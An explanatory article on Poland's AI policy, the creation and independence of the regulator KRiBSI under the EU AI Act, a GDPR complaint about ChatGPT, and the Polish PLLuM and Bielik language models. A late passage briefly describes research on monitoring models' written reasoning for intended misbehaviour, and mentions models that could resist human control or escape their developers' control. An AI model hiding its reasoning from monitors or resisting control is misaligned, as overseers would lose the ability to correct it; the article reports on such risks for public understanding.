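# Poland's AI policy, its PLLuM and Bielik language models, and supervision under the EU AI Act

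## How Poland has made AI policy since 2020

As a member of the European Union, Poland shares responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) policy with EU institutions. EU law, chiefly the AI Act of 2024, sets which AI systems companies may sell and on what conditions. The Polish government decides who enforces those rules in Poland, what research and computing power it funds, and which AI tools its own offices adopt. It has had a national AI strategy since December 2020. Since then it has commissioned a family of Polish language models, PLLuM, while a volunteer project has built another, Bielik. In 2026 it set up a regulator, KRiBSI (the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence), which now takes complaints and requests for individual opinions. Poles disagree about who should supervise AI, who should build Polish models and what the state should fund.

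### The 2020 Policy and its successor

Poland's Council of Ministers adopted the Policy for the Development of AI in Poland on 28 December 2020. The resolution that established it (Rada Ministrów, *Uchwała nr 196*, 2021) requires the minister for digital affairs to carry out the Policy and report to the Council by 1 September each year on the previous year. The Policy covered six areas: society, innovative companies, science, education, international cooperation and the public sector. It set goals for the periods up to 2023, up to 2027 and after 2027. In its later case for replacing the Policy (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Uzasadnienie*), the Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote that the aim was to help citizens, companies, researchers and public offices take advantage of AI while protecting human dignity and fair competition.

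It is hard to establish how much of this the government carried out. A ministry working group did issue recommendations on AI in finance in 2022, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a lawyers' guide. But business use of AI was low in 2024, when 5.9% of Polish companies with at least ten employees used it, against 13.5% across the EU, according to Eurostat. Only Romania had a lower share. This is weak evidence about the Policy, because many other things affect how many companies use AI.

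In May 2025 the ministry showed its AI working group a successor to the 2020 Policy, running to 2030, and in June it opened the document to public comment. Nearly 200 respondents proposed about 1,000 changes. In November 2025 the ministry published a new version, Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku*, with a foreword by the minister and his deputy, so Chambers describes the Policy as updated that month. But the government had not yet adopted it. On 15 April 2026 the resolution that would repeal the 2020 Policy, Rada Ministrów's *w sprawie ustanowienia „Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 roku”* (2026), was still a draft, with blanks for its number and date. Bankier.pl's *Przedsiębiorcy chcą „ulgi na adopcję AI”* (2026) reported that companies were still sending in comments in June. There is no sign that the Council of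 Ministers has adopted the resolution since, so the 2020 Policy appears to remain in force as of December 2026.

The draft has five goals, and Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2026), the official impact assessment, attaches numbers to them. These are some of them:

| Goal | Targets for 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| A coordinated AI ecosystem | Computing power for AI in the national research network PLGrid grows from 3 to 40 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) |
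| A society with practical AI skills | At least 30% of the population has more than basic skills; the number of AI graduates rises by 80% |
| An efficient state | 80% of bodies with public tasks use AI tools; 1,000 of them pilot PLLuM; court proceedings become 30% shorter |
| AI across the economy | 34% of small and medium-sized companies use AI; 50 companies a year test systems in regulatory sandboxes, under a regulator's guidance |
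| Trustworthy AI | Public trust in AI rises by at least 20% |

The 34% target for companies' use of AI is far above the ministry's own forecast. Rada Ministrów's *Polityka rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji w Polsce do 2030 r*, the April 2026 text of the Policy, uses a trend line to project that only 6.8% of Polish companies will use AI by 2030, and the same passage gives the goal as 10%. The forecast is probably too low, because its growth rate is taken from the spread of big-data software, and the EU average for AI rose by 5.5 percentage points in a single year. Even so, the ministry does not explain how it gets from either figure to 34%.

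The ministry entered zero for every year of its ten-year cost forecast for the Policy because, it said, the resolution creates no spending programme and each measure will need its own financial decision. The Policy does list existing funding. The state budget has put 33 million złoty into language models, with 20 to 30 million a year to follow. The ministry's other direct spending on AI, excluding supercomputing centres, exceeded 100 million złoty in 2025. The list also includes 13.8 billion złoty for the SMART Path, an EU-funded competition open to many kinds of innovation, so the total is not an AI budget.

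PIIT's *Uwagi do Polityki rozwoju sztucznej inteligencji do 2030 roku* (2025), the Polish IT industry chamber's comments on the 2025 draft policy, criticised the draft for not providing sufficient means to carry it out. The April 2026 version partly addresses that criticism by listing a responsible body and a deadline for each indicator and requiring the minister to publish a progress report every March. But the ministry would have three months after adoption to draw up the schedule of work, and some deadlines are already slipping. One indicator calls for 100 safety and ethics audits a year starting in 2026.

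Among the other respondents, AI Chamber, a business association, asked for a tax break for companies that adopt AI and a short operational plan that entrepreneurs could follow. The informatics committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences, Komitet Informatyki PAN (2026), welcomed the attention to research and doctoral training but regretted that the ministry had ignored its comments on the first version. Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog Polska (2026), a transparency group, asked for labels wherever public offices use AI, even if the software only ranks cases or drafts a letter for an official. It argued that citizens who do not know that software shaped a decision cannot ask how the software works or demand that a person check the decision.

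### The Ministry of Digital Affairs

Krzysztof Gawkowski, who is also a deputy prime minister, has headed the ministry behind these drafts since December 2023. Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state, is the deputy responsible for AI. The impact assessment lists him as the responsible official, and Standerski (2026) replied to a member of parliament who asked what long-term vision the government had for AI and which measures of progress it had set.

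The ministry coordinates AI policy across government, drafts the laws that put the AI Act into effect, pays for PLLuM and provides the new regulator's staff. It also runs AI HUB Poland, a platform meant to help public offices adopt AI, and in March 2026 it issued non-binding guidelines for officials who use AI tools. Its best-known product is mObywatel, the government's app for digital documents and services. A recent law requires the app to offer an AI assistant but forbids the assistant from processing users' personal data. Chambers calls this the first binding Polish rule to refer to the AI Act. Military AI is outside the ministry's remit because the Ministry of National Defence has had its own strategy since 2024.

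Gawkowski and Standerski have presented their priorities as a mixture of control and promotion. After the president signed the national AI law in July 2026, Interia Biznes' *Koniec z inwigilacją przez AI. Powstanie pierwsza w UE piaskownica regulacyjna* (2026) reported them as saying that it would bring algorithms in Poland under strict control and give companies a regulatory sandbox. The ministry's broader plan for all digital services has moved faster than the AI Policy. The Council of Ministers (Rada Ministrów) adopted it on 9 June 2026 as *Strategia Cyfryzacji Państwa* (2026). The plan aims, among other things, to make key public services fully digital by 2030, according to Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa. "Mówimy o dekadzie zmian"* (2026).

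### The AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly to companies and public bodies in Poland without having to be written into Polish law. Its rules depend on risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. High-risk systems are either stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as hiring, education, migration or access to essential services, or systems inside products that already have EU safety rules. Disclosure requirements apply to chatbots and generators of synthetic media, while most other software faces few or no new requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

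Supervision is divided the same way. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has sole responsibility for supervising general-purpose models. Each member state names a market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems on its territory, handles complaints and imposes penalties, and a notifying authority, which approves the private bodies that audit high-risk systems. The division between EU and national supervision is not always clear. If a Polish company builds a hiring tool on another firm's language model, the national authority supervises the tool and must cooperate with the AI Office, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief on the Polish regulator. But in early 2026 there was no guidance on how the two would run a joint investigation or share information.

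The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems inside products. They became the focus of a debate over whether the EU was regulating too much, too soon.

### The Council presidency and the Digital Omnibus

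Poland took part in that argument through its presidency of the Council of the EU, from January to June 2025. Ministers of the member states vote on EU laws in the Council, and its presidency rotates every six months. The country holding the presidency sets the agenda, looks for compromises and negotiates with the European Parliament on the Council's behalf. It cannot propose a law itself, because in most fields only the Commission may do that.

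Since the AI Act was already law, most of the digital work during Poland's six-month Council presidency concerned other subjects. In June 2025 the Council adopted a plan for handling large cyberattacks, and its negotiators agreed with Parliament on quicker procedures for cross-border data protection cases. On AI, Poland mainly pressed for simpler rules, and interface lists digital simplification among the presidency's key priorities. On 19 November 2025, less than five months after the presidency ended, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. The timing is consistent with Polish influence but does not prove it. The Commission cited its own consultations, which had identified practical obstacles such as member states' delays in naming authorities.

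Supporters of simplification argued that rules companies cannot yet follow raise costs without protecting anyone. Preparations for the rules were unfinished, which supported their argument. Companies were to show compliance mainly through technical standards, but in May 2026 Chambers expected none of the more than 30 planned standards to be final by August. Only nine of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by early 2026. Poland would have missed the August deadline, since KRiBSI received its enforcement powers only on 28 October 2026.

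Critics, including the digital-rights network EDRi, feared that simplification would weaken protection. A delay leaves job applicants and borrowers whom algorithms already sort without the protection of the high-risk duties for longer, and it rewards governments and standards bodies for being late. The Commission's first draft gave critics another reason for concern because the high-risk duties would start whenever the standards were ready, though no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those inside products. The Parliament's draft report called for fixed dates instead.

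The final amendments set fixed dates for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Council approved them on 29 June 2026, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. They took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the old deadline for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The Commission had proposed these dates as outer limits, so fixing them gave companies certainty but delayed protections for the public by the longest period proposed, which is 16 months for a hiring tool and one year for AI in a regulated product. However, the final text also adds prohibited practices and gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement,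 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### UODO and ChatGPT

Before any of these bodies could act, Poles could complain about an AI company to UODO, the Polish office that enforces the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Łukasz Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, for a biography of himself and found errors in it. He asked OpenAI to correct them and to tell him what it did with his data. His lawyer filed a complaint with UODO on 25 August 2023. According to the complaint, *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* (Gawroński, 2023), OpenAI had answered part of the request but had left out how it used personal data to train its models.

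The basic duties at issue require a company to have a legal ground for processing personal data, be open about the processing, give people access to their data on request, and correct false data. Correction is difficult for a language model because it generates each answer anew from billions of trained parameters and, unlike a database, has no single entry for Olejnik that can be edited. OpenAI can filter the model's outputs or retrain it, and a ruling could help settle whether either counts as correction under the GDPR.

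UODO announced its investigation of ChatGPT on 20 September 2023. Its president at the time, Jan Nowak, said that the case concerned many provisions of data protection law and that the office would ask OpenAI a series of questions (Dissent, 2023, *Poland investigates ChatGPT after alleged data privacy breach*). On 20 May 2025, UODO's president told the news service MLex that OpenAI would learn the result within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). A year later, Chambers still described the inquiry as open, and no decision has come to light since.

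By that point Olejnik had waited nearly 33 months. The AI Act would not have replaced his complaint, because the GDPR still governs access to personal data and its correction, and UODO enforces those rules. The AI Office in Brussels supervises the model behind ChatGPT.

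## Who should supervise AI in Poland, and against which dangers

Since 28 October 2026, anyone in Poland who believes an AI system breaks the EU AI Act can complain to KRiBSI. Its powers come from the Act on AI Systems, which parliament passed in July 2026. While the government was drafting the Polish law, two ministries disagreed about whether Poland needed a new agency, and KRiBSI's present form is a compromise between them.

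### The dispute over a new agency

In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs proposed an independent agency. KRiBSI would decide cases, and a separate Bureau, with 100 employees by 2027, would do the daily work. The plan would have cost 448.15 million złoty over ten years. According to interface, the ministry argued that Poland has few AI specialists, so if every existing regulator had to build its own AI team, they would compete for the same people and together spend more than a single central team.

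The Ministry of Finance replied that the AI Act does not require a new agency, which is correct, because the Act leaves the form of the authority to each country. The ministry first suggested a unit inside the Ministry of Digital Affairs and later a place within UKE, the telecoms regulator, as a cheaper solution. Lithuania set a precedent for using UKE by giving the whole task to its existing communications regulator.

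Both ministries wanted one body, which is unusual in the EU. By early 2026, 19 countries had named or proposed their authorities, and 17 had divided the work among existing regulators. France planned to use 14 regulators. Dividing the work leaves supervision with people who already know each sector, but a company that sells to several sectors may get different answers from different regulators. A single authority can give consistent answers, but it has to learn about hospitals, banks, schools and the police all at once. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026) calls this a gamble. His longer brief for interface cites Norway, where the same examiners once supervised both banks and insurers, and the loss of expertise outweighed the gain in consistency. Norway is one case from another field, and too few countries have begun enforcing the AI Act for a direct comparison.

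Business groups cared more about how the regulator would behave than about its place in the government. In its *Opinia do ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2024), the Polish Chamber of Commerce (KIG) wanted KRiBSI to spend its first period strengthening ties between companies, researchers and public offices. The Act gives KRiBSI several tasks that support innovation. ZPF, an association of financial companies, asked for supervision that is proportionate and consistent with the rules that banks and lenders already follow.

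One proposal in the public consultation would have let trade unions regularly review AI systems and demand changes. The ministry replied, in a table on gov.pl, that the bill covered only the parts of the EU AI Act due before August 2025 and that it would consider rules on high-risk systems later. The Polish law as passed gives unions no right of review, though they can file complaints and nominate people for KRiBSI's advisory council.

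UODO also had a claim to supervise AI. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, recommended that governments have those regulators supervise high-risk AI in areas such as policing and border control. UODO submitted an opinion on the Polish bill in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), but it has no seat on KRiBSI. It advises on personal data in sandboxes and names one of the five people who shortlist candidates for deputy chair. A minority motion recorded in a committee report of the Sejm (2026), the lower house of parliament, would have let the Ombudsman name a member of that panel too, but the Act does not provide for this.

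To end the deadlock, the Ministry of Digital Affairs sent a government committee two versions of the bill, one with the Bureau and one without. In February 2026 the committee approved the version without it. Ministry employees would do KRiBSI's daily work, with 70 specialists by 2027 and a budget of about 278 million złoty over ten years. The yearly spending limits in the final Act total 247.79 million złoty for 2026–2035, 45% less than the ministry first requested.

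The cut does not make KRiBSI small by European standards. Spain's dedicated AI agency had about 30 employees in mid-2025, though it shares supervision with six other bodies. The more serious problem with the compromise is that KRiBSI's staff work for a ministry.

### How independent KRiBSI is

*Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, as published in the Journal of Laws (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), gives KRiBSI seven members. The chair and two deputies are salaried. The other four are unpaid and come from the competition and consumer office UOKiK, the financial supervisor KNF, the broadcasting council KRRiT, and UKE, with one member from each. KRiBSI decides by simple majority in an open vote with at least five members present, so the four members from these regulators can outvote the chair and her deputies.

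These seats add less sectoral knowledge than they seem to. KNF knows lending and insurance, which are on the AI Act's list of high-risk areas. But that list also includes hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts, and none of the four regulators specialises in those.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have adequate money and staff. Several rules help protect KRiBSI's independence. The Sejm appoints the chair for five years with the consent of the Senate, the upper house. They can remove her early only for listed reasons, such as a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest or membership of a political party. Companies can challenge KRiBSI's decisions in court, and no minister can overturn those decisions.

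But the ministry controls much of what KRiBSI needs to work. Only ministry employees can lead inspections. An earlier draft of the Act gave the chair sole authority over personnel matters in those employees' unit, but the final version leaves those matters to the ministry's director general, who has to cooperate with the chair. The minister also monitors KRiBSI's spending limit and, if the chair's term ends early, picks the deputy who stands in.

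The ministry uses AI, so conflicts of interest are likely. If someone complained about the AI assistant in mObywatel, a ministry employee would inspect the ministry's own app. The Act declares such employees independent while they work for KRiBSI, but they would still depend on the ministry for their jobs. KRiBSI probably meets Article 70 when it votes, because the ministry does not choose most of the voters. It is more likely to fall short earlier, when ministry employees gather the evidence for the vote.

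The AI Act is stricter about who may supervise high-risk AI used by the police, border guards and courts. The supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body that meets the same conditions, and EU law requires such authorities to choose their own staff and have sole direction of them. It is hard to see how KRiBSI meets that condition.

The choice of chair added to the doubts. On 4 September 2026 the Sejm gave its marshal, or any 35 deputies, the right to nominate candidates (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?*). A week later there was one candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, then deputy director of the ministry's GovTech department (Łozińska, 2026, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*). She had also worked on the law, and the September 2025 impact assessment lists her as the contact for the bill (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, 2025).

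In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), twenty-two civil society organisations asked for a public hearing and a published list of candidates to chair KRiBSI. The Senate held a hearing on 15 September, where organisations questioned Krzypkowska about KRiBSI's independence. The Sejm appointed her three days later. Her background gives her detailed knowledge of the Act. It does not show that she will favour the ministry, her former employer, but it means that people will judge her independence by how she treats the first case involving the ministry.

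### From a complaint to a withdrawal order

Suppose a call-centre worker learns that her employer uses software to judge her mood from her voice. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety purposes. Her complaint could go through these steps:

1. She files the complaint online, or on paper if she cannot do so online. She describes the software and explains why she thinks it breaks the law.
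2. KRiBSI can inspect the employer. It normally gives seven days' notice and works remotely, but it can come in person and without notice if it has good reason to suspect harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Inspectors can demand documents, emails and access to computer systems.
3. If KRiBSI finds a possible breach, it opens proceedings against the employer, which can last up to six months. It can issue a warning that lists what the employer should do, such as blocking the software or informing staff. The employer has 21 days to report back.
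4. If KRiBSI finds that the software directly threatens life, health, safety or fundamental rights, it can order the employer to stop using it or the maker to withdraw it from the market. Proceedings about systems that pose such risks may last no more than seven days, and KRiBSI can make the order take effect immediately.
5. The company can appeal within a month to the competition and consumer protection court in Warsaw. Anyone who disobeys the order faces a fine or restriction of liberty, a sentence that can include community work.

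The worker has a weak position. Only the company under investigation is a party to the proceedings, so she cannot use the Act's appeal procedure if KRiBSI drops or settles the case. The six-month limit starts when KRiBSI notifies the company that it has opened proceedings, and the Act sets no deadline for deciding whether to open them, so someone in Olejnik's position could wait a long time for a first answer.

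KRiBSI can also impose the AI Act's fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. A company can reduce its fine by 20–70% if it stops the breach, tells KRiBSI everything relevant about it and accepts a settlement. The reduction is 30–90% if the company reported itself before any proceedings began. In exceptional cases KRiBSI can drop the penalty altogether. In return, the company gives up its right to appeal.

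Settlements are unavailable if the breach caused death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or major disruption to critical infrastructure. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also includes violations of fundamental rights, but the Polish Act does not rule out settlements for those. An employer that illegally monitored its workers' emotions could therefore settle. The option to settle gives companies a reason to admit abuses that outsiders would struggle to detect, though the people they monitored may find it too generous.

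### Advice, sandboxes and exemptions

A company that is unsure how the law applies to its product can pay 150 złoty for an individual opinion from KRiBSI. The company describes one issue and proposes an answer. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in complicated cases, and if it misses the deadline, the company's answer counts as the official opinion. The opinion binds KRiBSI in that case, and following it cannot harm the company, even if KRiBSI later changes its position. KRiBSI must publish its opinions after removing names and trade secrets.

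The AI Act does not require such opinions, and they are a cheap way for small companies to get legal certainty. The deadline is risky for the public, though, because a small staff could get more requests than it can answer in time, and companies' own readings of the law could then become binding opinions. Each company can apply only once every 30 days, which lowers that risk.

Companies can also compete for a place in a regulatory sandbox, where they test a system for six to twelve months. Small and medium-sized companies pay nothing. KRiBSI can exempt participants from duties such as technical documentation and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the AI Act's requirements. The list of possible exemptions does not include human oversight. For stand-alone systems, these duties will not apply until December 2027. Until then the sandbox will mainly offer advice, and afterwards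 participants can get an individual opinion within 14 days.

The Social Council, KRiBSI's advisory body, will have 9 to 15 unpaid members. Universities, business chambers, unions, the Ombudsman and registered organisations that work on AI or human rights can nominate candidates, but KRiBSI chooses the members. The Council's opinions do not bind KRiBSI, but the Council can ask KRiBSI to open proceedings and can ask the Sejm to remove the chair over a conflict of interest.

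The Act does not apply to national defence, the intelligence services or most research before real-world testing. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the intelligence services, oversees how those services use AI. The Internal Security Agency and the Foreign Intelligence Agency must cover AI in a separate part of their activity reports. A person who suspects that an intelligence service has used AI against them cannot get KRiBSI to investigate.

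### The first months

The ministry opened a public consultation on the bill in October 2024, but the bill reached the Sejm only in April 2026. Deputies passed it on 11 June as the *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Sejm, 2026). The Senate proposed 25 amendments on 25 June, and the Sejm accepted some of them on 3 July. President Karol Nawrocki signed the Act on 24 July.

Poland's Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems entered into force on 11 August, after the 14-day waiting period set by Article 127. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems entered into force with grace period* (2026) instead gives 27 July, the day the Journal of Laws published the Act. One provision applied from 28 July so that the ministry could start setting up KRiBSI's office. The rules on complaints, inspections, fines and individual opinions followed on 28 October.

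Poland missed the August 2025 deadline for EU countries to name their AI Act authorities, and the Act's bans had been in force for almost 21 months before a Polish regulator could enforce them.

Complaints were already arriving before then, according to *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), Rzeczpospolita's 30 September interview with Krzypkowska. By early November KRiBSI had held its first meeting, launched its online services and begun recruiting the Social Council. Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) reported that KRiBSI could now fine public bodies as well as companies.

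No decision or fine has come to light so far, and it would be early to expect one, because after an ordinary inspection a company has 14 days to respond to the findings and usually at least 30 more to correct any problems. Companies are still working out what an inspector might find. Rzeczpospolita's *Przed kontrolą KRiBSI. Jak uporządkować używanie AI w firmie* (2026), a guide from late November, advises them to begin by checking which AI features they use, because an update can add AI to software they have had for years.

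### Which dangers come first

At her Senate hearing, Krzypkowska said the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). On the day of her appointment, she said KRiBSI's first issue would be the labelling of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, as Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026) reported. All three practices already affect people, and KRiBSI can act on them without waiting for the delayed high-risk rules. The AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, and the Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

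Krzypkowska doubts that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will escape human control. In her September interview she called talk of agents taking control a clear case of anthropomorphism, because people write the agents that exist today. She also argued that people are behind AI's "black boxes" and cannot shift responsibility onto the technology.

This is a sound view of legal responsibility, since KRiBSI can fine a company but not a program. It is less convincing as a view of risk. People write the code that connects an agent to email or a bank account, but the language model inside the agent learns its behaviour in training. Its developers cannot predict everything it will do by reading that code, so a company that is fully responsible for an agent may still fail to control it.

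Some of the best-known Polish AI researchers take that possibility seriously. Wojciech Zaremba co-founded OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki became its chief scientist in 2024, and Aleksander Mądry led its first team for assessing catastrophic risks. All three co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper with roughly 40 authors about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It argues that developers can read this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but that the method is imperfect and future training could make it stop working. The paper treats misbehaviour that developers did not intend as a practical problem, though it does not predict that AI will take control.

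PauseAI, an international campaign with a Polish branch, goes much further. It wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. Polish institutions have mostly worked on more immediate problems. NASK, a state research institute, has an AI safety research centre that focuses on responsible development and use, and the Warsaw University of Technology opened a Centre for Trustworthy AI in October 2025.

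KRiBSI could not order such a pause, because the EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The Polish Act could be clearer about this. One sentence extends its rules on AI systems to general-purpose models unless the Act provides otherwise. The employers' organisation Konfederacja Lewiatan warned in *Propozycje poprawek Konfederacji Lewiatan do Projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) that this could wrongly suggest that Polish authorities were taking over the European Commission's powers. It proposed a clarification, which parliament did not adopt. EU law takes precedence, so the sentence cannot give KRiBSI those powers, but it may confuse companies.

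In practice, authority over the main dangers is divided like this:

| Danger | Who can act |
| --- | --- |
| Unlabelled deepfakes, emotion recognition at work, "undressing" apps | KRiBSI |
| Unfair software for hiring or lending | KRiBSI, with the main high-risk duties applying from December 2027 |
| False personal data in a chatbot's answers | UODO |
| A harmful agent built on another company's model | KRiBSI for the agent, the AI Office for the model |
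| A general-purpose model that helps attackers or resists human control | The AI Office |
| AI in the intelligence services | The prime minister or the coordinating minister |

When one company makes both a model and the chatbot built on it, the AI Office has powers over the chatbot too. Poland therefore depends on Brussels to supervise many of the AI products that Poles use most. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, insulted Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. According to Reuters, Gawkowski said he would report Grok to the European Commission and warned that ignoring hate speech driven by algorithms could harm humanity in the future.

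KRiBSI can still influence the debate about powerful models. It comments on the government's draft AI laws, and by 31 March each year its chair must send the Sejm a report on how general-purpose models are developing in Poland, what risks they may create and who is most exposed to them. The first report is due in March 2027, and Krzypkowska will have to address dangers that her office has no power to stop.

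## Who should build Polish language models: PLLuM and Bielik

KRiBSI cannot supervise the foreign language models that many Poles use, but Poland also has its own models, PLLuM and Bielik. Public research institutions develop PLLuM, while Bielik comes from volunteers who now have a foundation, SpeakLeash. Both teams publish open weights, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own computers.

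### The case for each approach

Public offices need to know where citizens' data go and be able to correct a model when the law changes. In *PLLuM*, the first consortium's account of its work, Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) wrote that Poland had largely depended on expensive foreign models that it could neither audit nor adapt. A state that commissions its own model can insist on licensed training text, official Polish and tests based on the questions citizens ask.

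Bielik offers much of the same control without a government client. Its volunteers set their own goals, and the project does not depend on one minister's budget. The state contributes time on a public supercomputer, and private backers include the parcel-locker company InPost. The model is small enough to run on a good consumer graphics card.

Sceptics ask why Poland should build two much smaller models that give worse answers when American and Chinese AI already converses very well in Polish. In *Po co Polsce własny model AI?*, Rotkiewicz (2026) put this question to Marek Magryś, director of the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków. In the sceptics' view, an office that chooses the Polish model out of loyalty serves citizens badly, and the money would be better spent on adapting the best model available.

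Magryś replied that Polish models are like forklifts and American ones like container ships. Both can move a ream of paper, but they suit different loads and customers. He said that neither Poland nor Europe can afford models on the American scale, but they can build smaller ones for specific tasks and run them without sending data to a cloud. He has a stake in the answer, since PLLuM and Bielik were both trained on Cyfronet's machines.

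His point about data is correct, but it applies to open-weight models in general. A Polish office can also download Google's Gemma or the Chinese model Qwen and run it in the same server room. The case for Polish models therefore depends on either their handling Polish matters better than foreign models of a similar size, which tests can show, or Poland needing people who can build models in case foreign developers stop publishing theirs. The second reason is a judgement about risk, and it justifies keeping the skills in Poland. Poland is not yet independent, however, because PLLuM builds on the American Llama and French Mistral models, and Bielik 11B builds on Mistral.

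### PLLuM and copyright

Six institutions led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology formed the first PLLuM consortium. The ministry granted it 14.5 million złoty, full-scale work began in early 2024, and the first models came out a year later. The project released 18 models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. HIVE AI, an eight-member consortium led by NASK, took over in 2025 with another 19 million złoty.

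Copyright was one of the project's main constraints. Its legal analysis concluded that researchers could use published works for non-commercial research within a closed group, though they needed consent to copy a long work in full. It found no such permission for a model open to the public, so every protected text in that model needed a licence. The consortium approached more than 50 publishers and other institutions and divided its text in two:

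| | Full corpus | Licensed corpus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | About 140 billion tokens | About 30 billion tokens |
| Contents | All the text the consortium had collected | Only text with an open licence or no copyright |
| Resulting models | "nc" versions, for non-commercial use | Versions that companies may also use |

These totals are uncertain. Elsewhere Kocoń and colleagues give 180 billion tokens for research and 8 billion for open models, and in the Polish text they count 139.9 billion and 5.0 billion. They describe the legal categories as provisional, which may explain part of the difference. By any of these counts, the fully open models learned from a small fraction of the text.

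As a result, they seem to know less about Poland. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on PLCC, a test with 600 questions about Polish history, geography, traditions, art, grammar and vocabulary. The non-commercial version of PLLuM-8x7B scored 68.17% and the fully open version 54.17%. Both started from the same Mistral model, so the extra text is the most likely reason for the 14-point gap.

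The non-commercial models are also legally awkward because anyone can download them, although the legal analysis allowed only a closed group of researchers to use the protected texts. The consortium argues that training extracts patterns, which copyright does not cover, and does not give the public access to the works. That argument is weaker if a model can reproduce passages it has memorised, and Kocoń and colleagues cite research showing that larger models memorise more.

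### Why PLLuM did not start from scratch

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and one designed mainly for English cuts Polish words into many small pieces. The consortium made its own tokenizer, which uses an average of 2.19 tokens per Polish word, against 3.14 for Mistral 7B. Since a model generates one token at a time, it would write a 500-word Polish letter in 1,095 steps instead of 1,570, about 30% fewer. The change made English less efficient, raising the average from 1.88 to 2.54 tokens per word.

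The consortium then trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with this tokenizer. It wrote grammatical Polish but often made up facts, and it did much worse on benchmarks than other models of its size. Kocoń and colleagues blame the small amount of training text, since the full Polish corpus had less than 0.2 trillion tokens and leading models learn from trillions. Nearly every sentence gives a model practice in grammar, but a particular fact may appear only a few times in the whole corpus.

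Continued pretraining avoids much of this problem by taking a model already trained on a huge, mostly English collection of text and training it further on Polish. Much of what the model learned about medicine or contracts carries over, so the Polish text can be used to improve its Polish and its knowledge of Poland. The consortium used this method for the models it released, even though their tokenizers handle Polish less efficiently.

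As a compromise, the team also tried adding Polish tokens to Llama's existing vocabulary. This cut the average from 4.27 to 3.30 tokens per Polish word and left the English average unchanged, but the resulting models did worse than those with the original vocabulary. The models with added tokens had trained on at most 10 billion tokens, and the team ran out of time to try the full corpus.

SpeakLeash has since come closer to combining efficiency with quality. According to *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), an 11-billion-parameter Bielik with a Polish tokenizer scored 64.11 on a set of Polish language tasks, compared with 65.93 for the ordinary version. An office that processes large amounts of Polish text might accept the lower score to gain speed.

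### How SpeakLeash built Bielik 11B v3

SpeakLeash began collecting text in November 2022. It built Bielik 11B v3 by enlarging Mistral 7B, which processes text through 32 layers in turn. The team joined layers 1 to 25 of one copy of the model to layers 8 to 32 of another, making 50 layers. (The paper's text says eight layers were removed from each copy, rather than seven, but that would leave 48.) The team then trained the enlarged model further so that the two parts worked together. The result has 11.2 billion parameters and runs on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

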